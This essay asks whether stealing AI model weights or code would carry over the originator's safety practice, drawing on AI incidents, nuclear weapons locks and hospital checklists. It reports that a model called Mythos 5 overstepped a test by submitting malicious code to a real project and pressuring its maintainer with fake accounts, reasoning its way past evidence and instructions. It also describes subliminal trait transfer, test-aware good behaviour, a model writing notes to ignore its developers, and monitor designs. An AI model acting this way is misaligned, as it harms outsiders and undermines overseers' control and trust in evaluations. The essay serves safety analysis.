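Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave one model, the teacher, a trait, had it produce data unrelated to the trait, and trained a second model, the student, on that data. In one experiment they instructed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded anything that was not a plain sequence. A student trained on the numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent before. They repeated this with a teacher that they had made misaligned, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. About a tenth of the student's answers to open questions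 were then misaligned, some of them violently so, while students of an ordinary teacher gave almost no misaligned answers.

The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same or nearly the same base model, and a short calculation shows why it should depend on that. Suppose both start with the same weights, and training has moved the teacher by a small step Δ. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. Training the student to imitate those outputs moves it by some positive multiple *c* of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Comparing the directions of the two steps gives

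student's step · teacher's step = *c* × |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. This result no longer follows if the two models start from different weights, because the student's *J* then differs from the teacher's.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax train their own base models, so distilling Claude should give their models only the behaviour visible in the answers they keep, not Claude's hidden flaws or scruples. Answers to coding tasks probably include few in which Claude refused to continue, and a distiller who wants a helpful model has good reason to discard those.

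The exception is a thief who already has weights. If they trained a stolen Claude model on the answers of a newer Claude model with the same starting point, the newer model's traits could pass to the stolen one unnoticed, and the thief would have no easy way to know which ones had.

### Filters, monitors and tests

The safety systems around a model are mostly software, so a code thief could take them, but might have to adapt them before use. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, begins with small classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. Each classifier learns the internal patterns of one model, so a thief who took the monitoring code but not the weights would have to retrain the classifiers for their own model.

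Monitoring also takes substantial computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the activity being monitored. It also relies on people to respond to its alerts, so a thief who ran the monitoring without such staff would get only a log.

Evaluation code is the easiest layer to copy, because its makers publish much of it. AISI has released its testing platform, Inspect, and other tools as open source, as Anthropic has with Petri, which places a model in simulated situations to see how it behaves. Anyone who steals tests may also copy their faults. Anthropic traced four incidents to cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. In these evaluations, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it was on the open internet.

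The industry's account of its safeguards is mostly about these layers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes member companies' controls on the model and the system around it, and leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. The report is one of a series, so the omission is a choice of scope, but it fits the pattern that the safeguards companies can most easily pass on are ones a thief could also take.

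### Reading a test result

The judgement people use to interpret tests is harder to see than the tests themselves. AISI needed a lot of it in 2026, after one of its own evaluations went wrong.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of the institute's research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. Testers had set Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to get into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. They had left internet access on, as they then did for all such tests, and Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts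 to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had reasoned that the maintainer was a character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the model's reasons to decide whether this was an understandable mistake, and judged fifteen kinds of reason clearly invalid. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which the model took as a sign of bait. This reason appeared in 90 per cent of Mythos 5's answers when the investigators asked whether the maintainer was real. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file, so it is no evidence either way. In 12 per cent of answers the model took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. Other reasons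 were circular. The model reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, so its designers must control the person who stood in the way.

Every invalid reason Mythos 5 gave favoured carrying on, and it gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. The investigators therefore concluded that the cause was probably motivated reasoning rather than a lack of ability, with the model reaching whatever conclusion would let it finish the task acceptably.

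They then tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They replayed the moment before it in a simulation with no internet connection and added up to sixteen clarifications to the model's notes, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They first reworded passages where the model had called real people "personas", so that they would not partly be testing the effect of a misleading word. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with all sixteen. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

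This bears on Anthropic's instruction about stolen weights, under which Claude is supposed to recognise strong evidence about its situation and then give up the task. Mythos 5 had strong evidence that a stranger was real, but it reasoned its way back to the task. Judging whether an operator is a thief is a different problem, but a model that so consistently misjudges whether a stranger is real shouldn't be relied on to recognise a thief.

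A broader evaluation, of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, shows why safety scores need interpretation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. A thief who ran the same test code would see two perfect scores. Järviniemi and colleagues read the reasoning behind them and found that Opus 5.5 held back mainly because the attack was out of scope or harmful, whereas GPT-5.5 mainly expected practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse against an easier target. Opus 4.8's rate of 8 per cent was probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it filled its context window before the test had finished.

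Opus 5.5's perfect score has a different weakness. When something happens in none of 300 runs, statisticians usually take its true rate to be below about 3/300, or 1 per cent, but that estimate applies to ordinary use only if the runs resemble it. The newer Anthropic models often reasoned that they might be in a test of alignment, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore declined to credit the improvement to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains it. The two teams had shared their findings and worked closely together, so the files did not settle the question.

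GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, correctly reasoned in 89 per cent of its runs that the results its tools returned were made up. The investigators left it out of their main analysis of the incident because they could not tell what it would have done if it had thought the situation was real. They kept it in the broader evaluation because the attack broke its instructions even in a simulation. In that evaluation, it attempted the attack in 32 per cent of runs. They advise other testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing around it is real, as Mythos 5 wrongly did about a real person.

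Some of this judgement is now in writing. Anyone, including a thief, can read the fifteen invalid reasons, and a model can look for them, as Opus 5 did when it sorted the answers for the investigators. But the list covers only the excuses that certain models gave in one kind of exercise, and it has the same weakness as Collins's eight-item list for judging physics papers. The next model will give other excuses, and someone will have to notice that they are bad. Some of the evidence is also weak, because the investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour, and looked only at cybersecurity exercises.

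Much of the judgement in this case came from a British government institute rather than the originator. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has since received the transcripts for its own review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that in November 2026 the company began letting assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work on its premises. An intruder who copied every file at the company would not get these assessors.

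### The power to stop

Rules for releasing a model are easy to copy. Under OpenAI's public *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The rules matter only if the leaders sometimes accept advice they would rather not hear.

There is evidence that safety at OpenAI resides partly in people's authority to stop work. In August 2026 the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. At another time OpenAI paused employees' use of a new model after incidents during long tasks. It might have done less without the public embarrassment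 of July. Still, somebody had the authority to stop an expensive project, and stolen files would not give anyone at the thief's organisation that authority.

Part of incident response is also easy to copy. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a process that OpenAI introduced in September, under which any employee can flag a suspected case. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Staff who are overruled when they think a case should be public can take it to senior leaders. A thief could adopt this process quickly, but it would be useful only if employees expected to keep their jobs after using it.

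The rest of a developer's safety practice depends on records. After its own incidents, Anthropic scanned past transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. A thief starts with no transcripts, so they cannot check whether the stolen model has done something before, and will not be able to check later unless they keep logs from the first day.

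Like capability, safety practice is becoming easier to copy, largely because lessons from incidents tend to be written into files over time. OpenAI found 27 cases in which an unreleased model had written instructions into its own notes, including some instructions to ignore its developers' messages, and has publicly warned others to look for this. It also builds new evaluations from incidents, so what its staff learned from a failure becomes a test that anyone with the code can run.

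### What the premise should claim

Premise 2 is wrong if we count by layers, because four of the seven safety layers are wholly or largely in files, and a thief who took the weights and the whole code base would have them. These layers need more from their new owner than capability does. A stolen model can write code as soon as the thief has it running, but a stolen filter does nothing until somebody chooses to put it in front of the model, finds the chips to run it, responds to its alerts and accepts that it will block some work.

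The premise should therefore be that most of a company's safety practice either exists in people and institutions or depends on them to work. The objection that safety is also written down does not refute this version. A thief who takes only weights gets a model that may refuse some requests for a while, plus whatever is free to download. A thief who takes everything and wants to rebuild the originator's safety practice could in principle rebuild more than half of it.

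## What happens when safety practice is shared on purpose

Premise 3 is that theft moves copyable things more easily than people's unwritten knowledge and habits. There is little direct evidence about stolen safety practice, because few thieves look for it, but its owners have often tried to share it. If safety practice transfers poorly even when the owner wants to share it and the recipient wants to have it, a thief should end up with still less. Attempts to share it are well documented for both nuclear weapons and hospitals.

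### Code locks for other countries' bombs

A permissive action link is a code lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the code. Senior commanders release the code only when they order the weapon's use, so neither a rogue officer nor a thief can easily set it off. An environmental sensing device guards against accidents, such as a bomb rolling off a lorry. It measures conditions such as acceleration or air pressure and keeps the firing circuit open until they match a real flight to a target.

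An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion could start a war, so the United States had an interest in its rivals also having devices to prevent one. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four cases in which the United States might have helped, and asked why the help reached the other country in some cases but not others.

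The earliest case is from 1961 to 1963, when the United States shared the idea of locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. The American locks were new, and little more than combination locks wired into the firing circuit. American officials told their Soviet counterparts about them, and in December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a public speech. Soviet engineers knew their own weapons and could build a switch, so they needed only the idea. McNaughton spoke two months after the Cuban missile crisis, which suggests that countries can share a safety idea even when relations between them are poor.

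By the 1990s the locks had become complex, and designers put them deep inside the warhead, where anyone trying to bypass them would probably wreck it. Engineers who help another country fit such a lock have to discuss how that country's warheads work, and perhaps reveal how their own do. From 1990 to 1999 the United States did not give China this help.

Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998, is the third case and runs to 2003. The United States helped it guard its nuclear sites and train staff, but held back the more advanced devices. American officials worried that transferring them would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars the nuclear powers it recognises from helping any other state, including Pakistan, make nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden backdoor through which Washington could disable their weapons.

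The United States shared complex safety technology with Russia from 1994 to 2007, along with the know-how to use it. Engineers at the two countries' weapons laboratories had begun visiting each other in 1992 and worked together for years.

| Recipient | Safety technology | Ties between engineers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple code locks | Few | Soviet engineers built their own from the idea |
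| China, 1990–99 | Complex devices | Recent, then cut off | No transfer |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Few | Help with guarding and training only |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex devices | Close, over many years | Transfer of devices and know-how |

Ding concludes that sharing the idea is enough to spread simple devices, while complex ones also require tacit knowledge, which engineers will pass on only to people they trust. This is plausible because engineers who talk about a warhead have to judge sentence by sentence what they may say, and people who have worked together for years know how much they can disclose. Such colleagues are also better placed to convince each other that a device has no backdoor.

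Four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust from the effects of everything else that differed between them. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and its weapons laboratories badly needed partners, which may have mattered as much as trust did. Relations between governments also matter, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union in 1962 was a more dangerous enemy than China in 1995.

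Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that some of the same logic applies to AI. He recommended that American and Chinese scientists build up technical cooperation now, so that they already know each other if very powerful AI creates an urgent need to share safety techniques.

### What American laboratories taught China

Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and has visited China about forty times. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) covers both China's weapons laboratories, where cooperation failed, and its civilian nuclear industry, where it largely worked.

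Harold Agnew, an earlier Los Alamos director, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen. Chinese specialists there asked for help with code locks, and Agnew took the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument was also weaker than it was for Pakistan, since the treaty recognises China as a nuclear power. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues believed that China might have got help with the locks from Russia.

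They also concluded that China had built its arsenal mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling to keep it safe. Its warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design standard under which an explosion at any single point in the weapon's conventional explosive produces no significant nuclear yield. The warheads also did not yet seem to contain insensitive explosives, which fire and impact are much less likely to set off. China claimed to have demonstrated such explosives in a July 1996 test, so it made that improvement without American engineers.

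In 1999 an official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had meanwhile obtained basic design information on several modern American warheads by espionage, and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. China had thus asked openly for a safety device and been refused, but had obtained weapons information by theft. This is the closest case in the nuclear record to theft moving capability without safety practice, although the panel thought China had used the information to improve its own designs and had probably not copied American warheads.

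Cooperation on civilian nuclear security was slower but went much better. From 1984 Chinese scientists attended American courses on how to measure and account for nuclear material, so that nobody could remove any unnoticed. In March 1994 Hecker toured the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing and found its safety and security practices lax or non-existent. By that July five of the Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories, and Hecker says they formed the foundation of China's system. He reports a dramatic change since his tour.

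American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a cooperative programme in the mid-1990s, but officials in Washington confined it to a few approved topics, and the American scientists lost the close ties they had formed with Chinese weapons designers. In 1999 the Cox Report, a congressional committee's report on Chinese espionage, ended the contact. A few years later a Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, offered to resume it if Washington stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. American officials were willing to call it legal but could not agree to call it beneficial. The laboratories have never resumed cooperation.

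On the civilian side, the two countries improved protection at eleven facilities before the 2008 Beijing Olympics and opened a training centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American foundation that works on nuclear risks, says that rivalry between the countries has since derailed official engagement, but that the foundation helped bring experts from both sides together at the centre in July 2026.

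Willing recipients still had to be persuaded that they had a problem. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues said it was not a problem in China, and it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. Hu Side, former head of China's weapons academy, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear material and related tasks, and that the academy was more interested in joint work on basic science. China's cooperation with Russia's weapons institutes, which Washington did not supervise, dealt mostly with science relevant to weapons and much less with safety and security.

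Hecker ran part of this programme and defends it, so his account of its benefits calls for some caution. He is also inconsistent about how far the new practices reached. He writes that Americans cannot be sure how far China's weapons complex adopted the civilian improvements, because they lost contact with it. That is better supported than his later statement that he believes cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites.

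His most relevant observation about theft is that China was "much more after the 'how' rather than the 'what'". In 1981 China's vice-premier, Fang Yi, asked the Los Alamos physicist Louis Rosen how China could catch up in science. Rosen advised sending hundreds of its brightest young scientists abroad every year, for at least a year each. Those who returned to the weapons programme brought back habits, such as testing computer codes against experiments, more than secrets. Copying a file doesn't transfer such habits, which improve both capability and safety.

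Countries can, over time, adopt safety practices developed elsewhere. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power and often leads the world on these measures. China's nuclear regulators worked with American ones for decades, and someone who steals technology could not expect that kind of cooperation.

### A checklist leaves Michigan

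The numbers from hospitals are better than those from nuclear weapons because hospitals can count their failures. A central line is a tube that doctors place in a large vein near the heart to deliver drugs or monitor a patient. Germs can enter the body along the tube, and in the early 2000s these infections may have killed up to 28,000 intensive care patients a year in the United States.

The Michigan Keystone project began in 2003 with the aim of reducing bloodstream infections from catheters. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes how it worked. Staff were to wash their hands, cover the patient and themselves with sterile barriers, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the groin as a site, and remove lines that were no longer needed. None of these steps was new, but the project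 added a checklist, a trolley with all the supplies, and a rule that staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency.

Each unit also appointed at least one doctor and one nurse as team leaders, who joined conference calls every other week and met teams from across the state twice a year. Every unit received regular reports of its own infection rate and ran a programme to improve its safety culture.

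The analysis covered 103 intensive care units and 375,757 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day). The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per thousand catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. At the mean rates, a unit with 150 catheter-days a month would go from about fourteen infections a year to two or three.

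The antiseptic, chlorhexidine, spread faster than anything else. At the start, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in the central-line kits their intensive care units used. The project wrote to the hospitals' chief executives explaining the evidence, and six weeks later 56 hospitals stocked it and 43 had it in the trolleys. A letter was enough to get the antiseptic adopted, but teaching nurses to interrupt senior doctors took months of meetings and calls.

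Pronovost and colleagues had no control group, because every unit wanted to take part and choose when to start. They admit that this weakens the case that the project caused the fall in infections. A later randomised trial outside Michigan found that hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

England then tried to repeat the result. Matching Michigan ran from 2009 to 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units, which joined in four successive groups. By the end, their infection rate had fallen by about 60 per cent to 1.48 per thousand catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's figure. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* cautions that units varied widely in how they detected and reported infections. A bigger difficulty is that units still waiting to join were improving as fast as those already in the programme, and so were parts of the same hospitals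 that the programme did not cover.

For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) observed 19 units for about 910 hours while the programme was running and interviewed 98 staff there. In one of the 17 units taking part, staff said the programme had transformed their work. In five it had boosted efforts already under way, and in eleven it changed little.

Staff knew and widely used the recommended procedures, even in the two units that had not joined the programme. The English health department had promoted them since 2007. But only eight of the 17 units understood that someone was meant to go through the checklist while the doctor inserted the line, and only two always used it that way. Many staff regarded the programme as another government order about a problem they had already solved, and in one unit somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and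 wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

The transformed unit did not have that confidence. When it began measuring its infections, it found many more than anyone had expected. A young consultant (a senior doctor) told nurses to watch insertions and interrupt anyone who made a mistake, including the consultant. The unit's infection rate fell to zero.

### The surgical checklist and the dispute over it

The World Health Organization (WHO) drew up a nineteen-item checklist for surgery as a whole, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Some items are as basic as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and published the results in 2009 as *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce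 Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

The Canadian province of Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced the checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The results were consistent with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more, so they rule out a halving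 like the one in the WHO study but not a modest benefit.

Doctors have argued ever since about why the effect shrank. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a founder of the patient safety movement, wrote in an editorial alongside the Ontario paper that the hospitals had probably not really used the checklist. They self-reported using it in more than nine operations out of ten, but ticking a box takes less time than having the conversation it stands for. The observers in England saw something similar, which supports Leape's explanation but doesn't prove it for Ontario.

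A related explanation is that hospitals adopted the checklist without the culture that made it work. One junior doctor in England described inserting central lines wearing only gloves, because that was how a particular consultant did it and refusing would have made the rest of the day miserable. A checklist cannot help much there unless junior staff can enforce it. Dmitry Kovchegin makes a similar point about nuclear security in the collection *Rising to the Challenge* (Roth, Knight-Boyle and colleagues, 2026). He argues that countries differ in how readily people challenge their superiors, and that international best practice may need adapting before it will take hold.

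The staggered start in England favours the explanation that care was already improving. If so, Matching Michigan is weak evidence that safety practice is hard to transfer. The procedures had already reached English hospitals through government policy, research papers and professional pressure, which left less for the official programme to improve. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that units could follow the procedures well and keep infections low without taking part. Their conclusion does not favour the programme, even though one of them, Julian Bion, had been its senior clinical lead.

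Improvement already under way explains much of what happened in England, where the infections were falling everywhere. In Ontario, outcomes barely improved, and poor uptake seems a likelier explanation, though the hospitals' low initial death rate also left little room for a large gain.

### Why theft is not simply worse sharing

A thief would do worse than these recipients at acquiring tacit knowledge, because a thief can't call the originator's engineers or spend a year working beside them. But some of the obstacles in the nuclear cases came from the owner's caution. American engineers could not help with Chinese locks without discussing warhead design, and an intruder who copies the design doesn't need permission to see it. Theft might therefore transfer a complex safety device more completely than official sharing would.

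A company may also have less fear of backdoors in a safeguard it stole than in one it was given. If an American company offered a Chinese one a classifier to block dangerous requests, the recipient might reasonably suspect a hidden trigger, since nobody can read a trained classifier line by line. A thief who copied the classifier that the American company itself uses would have less to fear, because the company is unlikely to have sabotaged its own safeguards.

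The recipient's willingness matters more. Nearly all the recipients in these cases wanted the safety practice, or at least worked for governments that did. Many thieves are probably more like the eleven English units that changed little, whose staff had the safety measures but were confident that they didn't need them. A thief who has just obtained a better AI model than anyone else in the country may well feel the same.

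None of this evidence shows on its own that safety practice is harder to transfer than capability. Capability can be hard to transfer too, as the British laser builders found. But missing capability is easier for the recipient to notice. When a copied laser didn't fire, its builders knew at once and telephoned somebody. A copied safety practice can fail without any sign. Staff in some English units took low infection figures as evidence that they didn't need to change anything, though they had not always collected the figures carefully enough to know. A thief will notice if a stolen model won't run and keep working until it does, but may learn that their monitoring misses things only after an accident.

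### The AI equivalent of a code lock

Here, a safety measure is simple if a competent recipient can build it from a description and it keeps working without much further judgement. Seat belts are simple because any carmaker can copy one by looking at it, without needing to know how to build an engine. They also come with a stolen car, though the driver still has to fasten one. A complex measure has to fit the details of a particular system or depends on its operator's skill.

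A code lock stops someone who has a weapon from using it without the code. The equivalent for AI would be to keep a model's weights encrypted except inside chips that release the key only after several authorised people approve, so an intruder who copied the encrypted file could not use it. A cruder version, a rule that no one person can start the model alone, could be explained to another developer in a sentence, as the early American locks were. The encrypted version is more like the later American locks, because it has to work with the developer's own chips and serving software. If the weights are ever unencrypted in ordinary memory, a thief can take them from there. The encrypted version also controls only who runs a model and does not make the model behave well for an authorised user.

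Anthropic's instruction to Claude about stolen weights is roughly comparable to a bomb's environmental sensing device, but the device measures physical forces, which are much harder to fake than text.

Other measures that AI developers use differ in how far an idea alone would carry them.

| Measure | Can a competent developer build it from a description? | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
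| Two people approve access to the weights | Yes | Managers who don't waive the rule |
| Tests run without internet access | Yes | Someone who checks the settings |
| Logs of the model's actions from the first day | Yes | Storage, and someone to read them |
| A waiting period before staff use a new model | Yes | Leaders who accept the delay |
| Dangerous material filtered out of training data | Mostly | A new training run |
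| Classifiers that read a model's internal activity | Only in outline | Retraining for each model, and staff for the alerts |
| Judging why a model behaved well in a test | No | Experienced testers |

The four measures at the top would take a thief little effort and might prevent much harm. They are not foolproof. Internet access that should not have been there played a part in the incidents at both AISI and Anthropic, which understood the danger very well. Still, a thief who adopted only those four would be much safer than one who adopted nothing, and any thief can learn about them from published reports.

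The idea of filtering training data is public, but it is useless to someone who has stolen only a model's weights, because that model has already been trained. It can help only a thief who trains new models.

Software also differs from weapons because people can share the finished product as easily as the idea. A warhead lock sent to Moscow could not be expected to fit the weapons there, but a developer anywhere can download AISI's testing tools and run them the same day. In this respect, AI safety measures are more like surgical checklists than warhead locks. Every hospital in Ontario could get an exact copy of the checklist, but whether it saved lives depended on how the hospital used it.

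RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that technical help with safety might also advance China's AI capabilities, as help with warhead locks might have revealed warhead design. It says that working together on matters such as risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer. Sharing these measures transfers little capability, but an organisation can adopt them on paper and ignore them in practice, so sharing them would probably need the long contact between people that RAND recommends starting early.

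A thief is likely to adopt some safety measures without persuasion. Soviet leaders had their own reason to want code locks on nuclear weapons, since the locks also stopped their officers from using a weapon without orders. A government that had stolen a frontier model would have the same reason to control which of its officials could run it, and might install a lock sooner than the originator did. It would have no such reason to install a filter that blocks its own requests.

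## Whether the thief's own safety practice would be worse

A thief who doesn't take the originator's safety practice still has their own and can add to it. Theft immediately raises the thief's capability but not their safety practice, so the gap between the two widens. How dangerous the wider gap is, and how soon it closes, depends on how good the thief's practice is and how fast it improves. People who worry about theft usually assume that the thief's practice is worse than the originator's and will stay worse.

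### Unable or unwilling

A thief may neglect safety because it can't do better or because it doesn't want to. In the first case, it would like to know whether the stolen model will attack strangers' computers, but it has no experienced testers or logs and doesn't know which test results to distrust. In the second, it could train the model to refuse requests for malware but chooses not to, perhaps because it wants to use the model to write malware.

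The remedy depends on whether the thief is unable or unwilling to work safely. Published tests, frank accounts of incidents and time with experienced engineers help an unable thief. Long stays at American laboratories, for example, helped the Chinese scientists who set up their country's system for tracking nuclear material. An unwilling thief has no use for such help and will respond, if at all, to laws, customers or the fear of retaliation. Mistaking one kind of thief for the other can do harm. When contact between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended in 1999 over espionage, Chinese engineers also lost exchanges that might have taught them safer habits. Offering safety training to a thief who has no intention of using it mostly helps the thief appear responsible.

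A thief could make a stolen model less safe by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on openly published models, cites research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they train it further for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. The same could happen to a thief who adapted a stolen model to its own language and files, and anyone who examined that model would probably conclude that the thief had removed the safeguards on purpose.

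Theft also prevents some safety work, because the thief has to keep the theft secret. A company that built its model openly can ask AISI or METR to test it, but a thief that asked would have to explain where the model came from. Even a careful thief would therefore have to do without the kind of outside help that was used to understand Mythos 5's behaviour.

### What holds a developer back

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the best-known case that thieves would behave worse, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped produce. They write that stolen weights would pose much the same risks as openly published ones, possibly without any of the mitigations. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that encourage frontier companies to be careful. They knew of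 no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so this is a prediction from incentives rather than an observation.

The prediction fits a thief who stays hidden better than a company that puts what it took into a product, because the company has customers, a reputation and its own government to answer to. Moonshot, which Anthropic and the American agencies accuse of distilling Claude, is an example. When it announced its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October 2026, it said it had reduced the model's ability to attack computer systems. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed data about cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general coding skills. It said it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

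Filtering was a sensible safeguard for a model whose weights Moonshot planned to give away, because it is harder to undo than refusal training. It is less clear how much filtering achieved, since a model that keeps its general coding skills will keep some skill at hacking. Moonshot's standard was also modest, because a model can be very good at hacking without being the best in the world at it. The evidence comes from the company's own announcement.

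Moonshot's motives are not clear either. The week before, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities. Published weights leave the country as soon as someone abroad downloads them, so Moonshot may have had the draft rules in mind. If so, legal constraints influenced an accused distiller more than the prediction allows for.

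Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computers can run the model without Moonshot's safety practice, so that practice stops mattering much. If distillation did contribute to Kimi's skills, then part of Claude's capability has reached people whom neither Anthropic nor Moonshot can supervise, and the main concern is the safety practice of the least careful of them.

### A state that wants to be obeyed

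A secret government programme has no customers or public reputation to protect. But governments want the systems they use to obey them, which gives the programme a motive for safety work that a criminal or careless company may lack.

Chinese leaders often call for AI to be secure and controllable. When Xi Jinping spoke at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, commentators seized on his support for open models, but his next point was a call to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability" (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Webster shows that this pairing goes back to at least 2014, and that China's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving development and security equal weight. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) reports that Xi called for humans to keep AI under their control when he was in Washington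 two months after the Shanghai speech, although neither government agreed to slow anything down.

This interest in control covers only part of what safety practice is for. A state that wants a model to obey it may also want the model to break into foreign networks or watch its own citizens, and a perfectly obedient model would do both. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes a version of this point, arguing that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies" because the Communist Party's political goals remain central. An intelligence service in any country that stole a model for its hacking skill would want to control it but would have no interest in making it refuse harmful requests.

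A state may also want an obedient model without knowing how to make one. Anthropic has worked on this problem longer than most, yet Mythos 5 sometimes went ahead with its attack in simulation even when explicitly told not to. A state that stole such a model would be left with the part of the problem that Anthropic hasn't solved.

Officials must also believe there is a problem. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, is the best running account of what they think. One issue covers a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The newsletter also reports the think tank's finding that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In March 2026 the national computer emergency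 team warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, leak its user's data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued its own guidance, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the newsletter notes that the ministry was worried about the agent spreading misinformation. Both are real concerns, but neither is about an agent escaping its owner's control.

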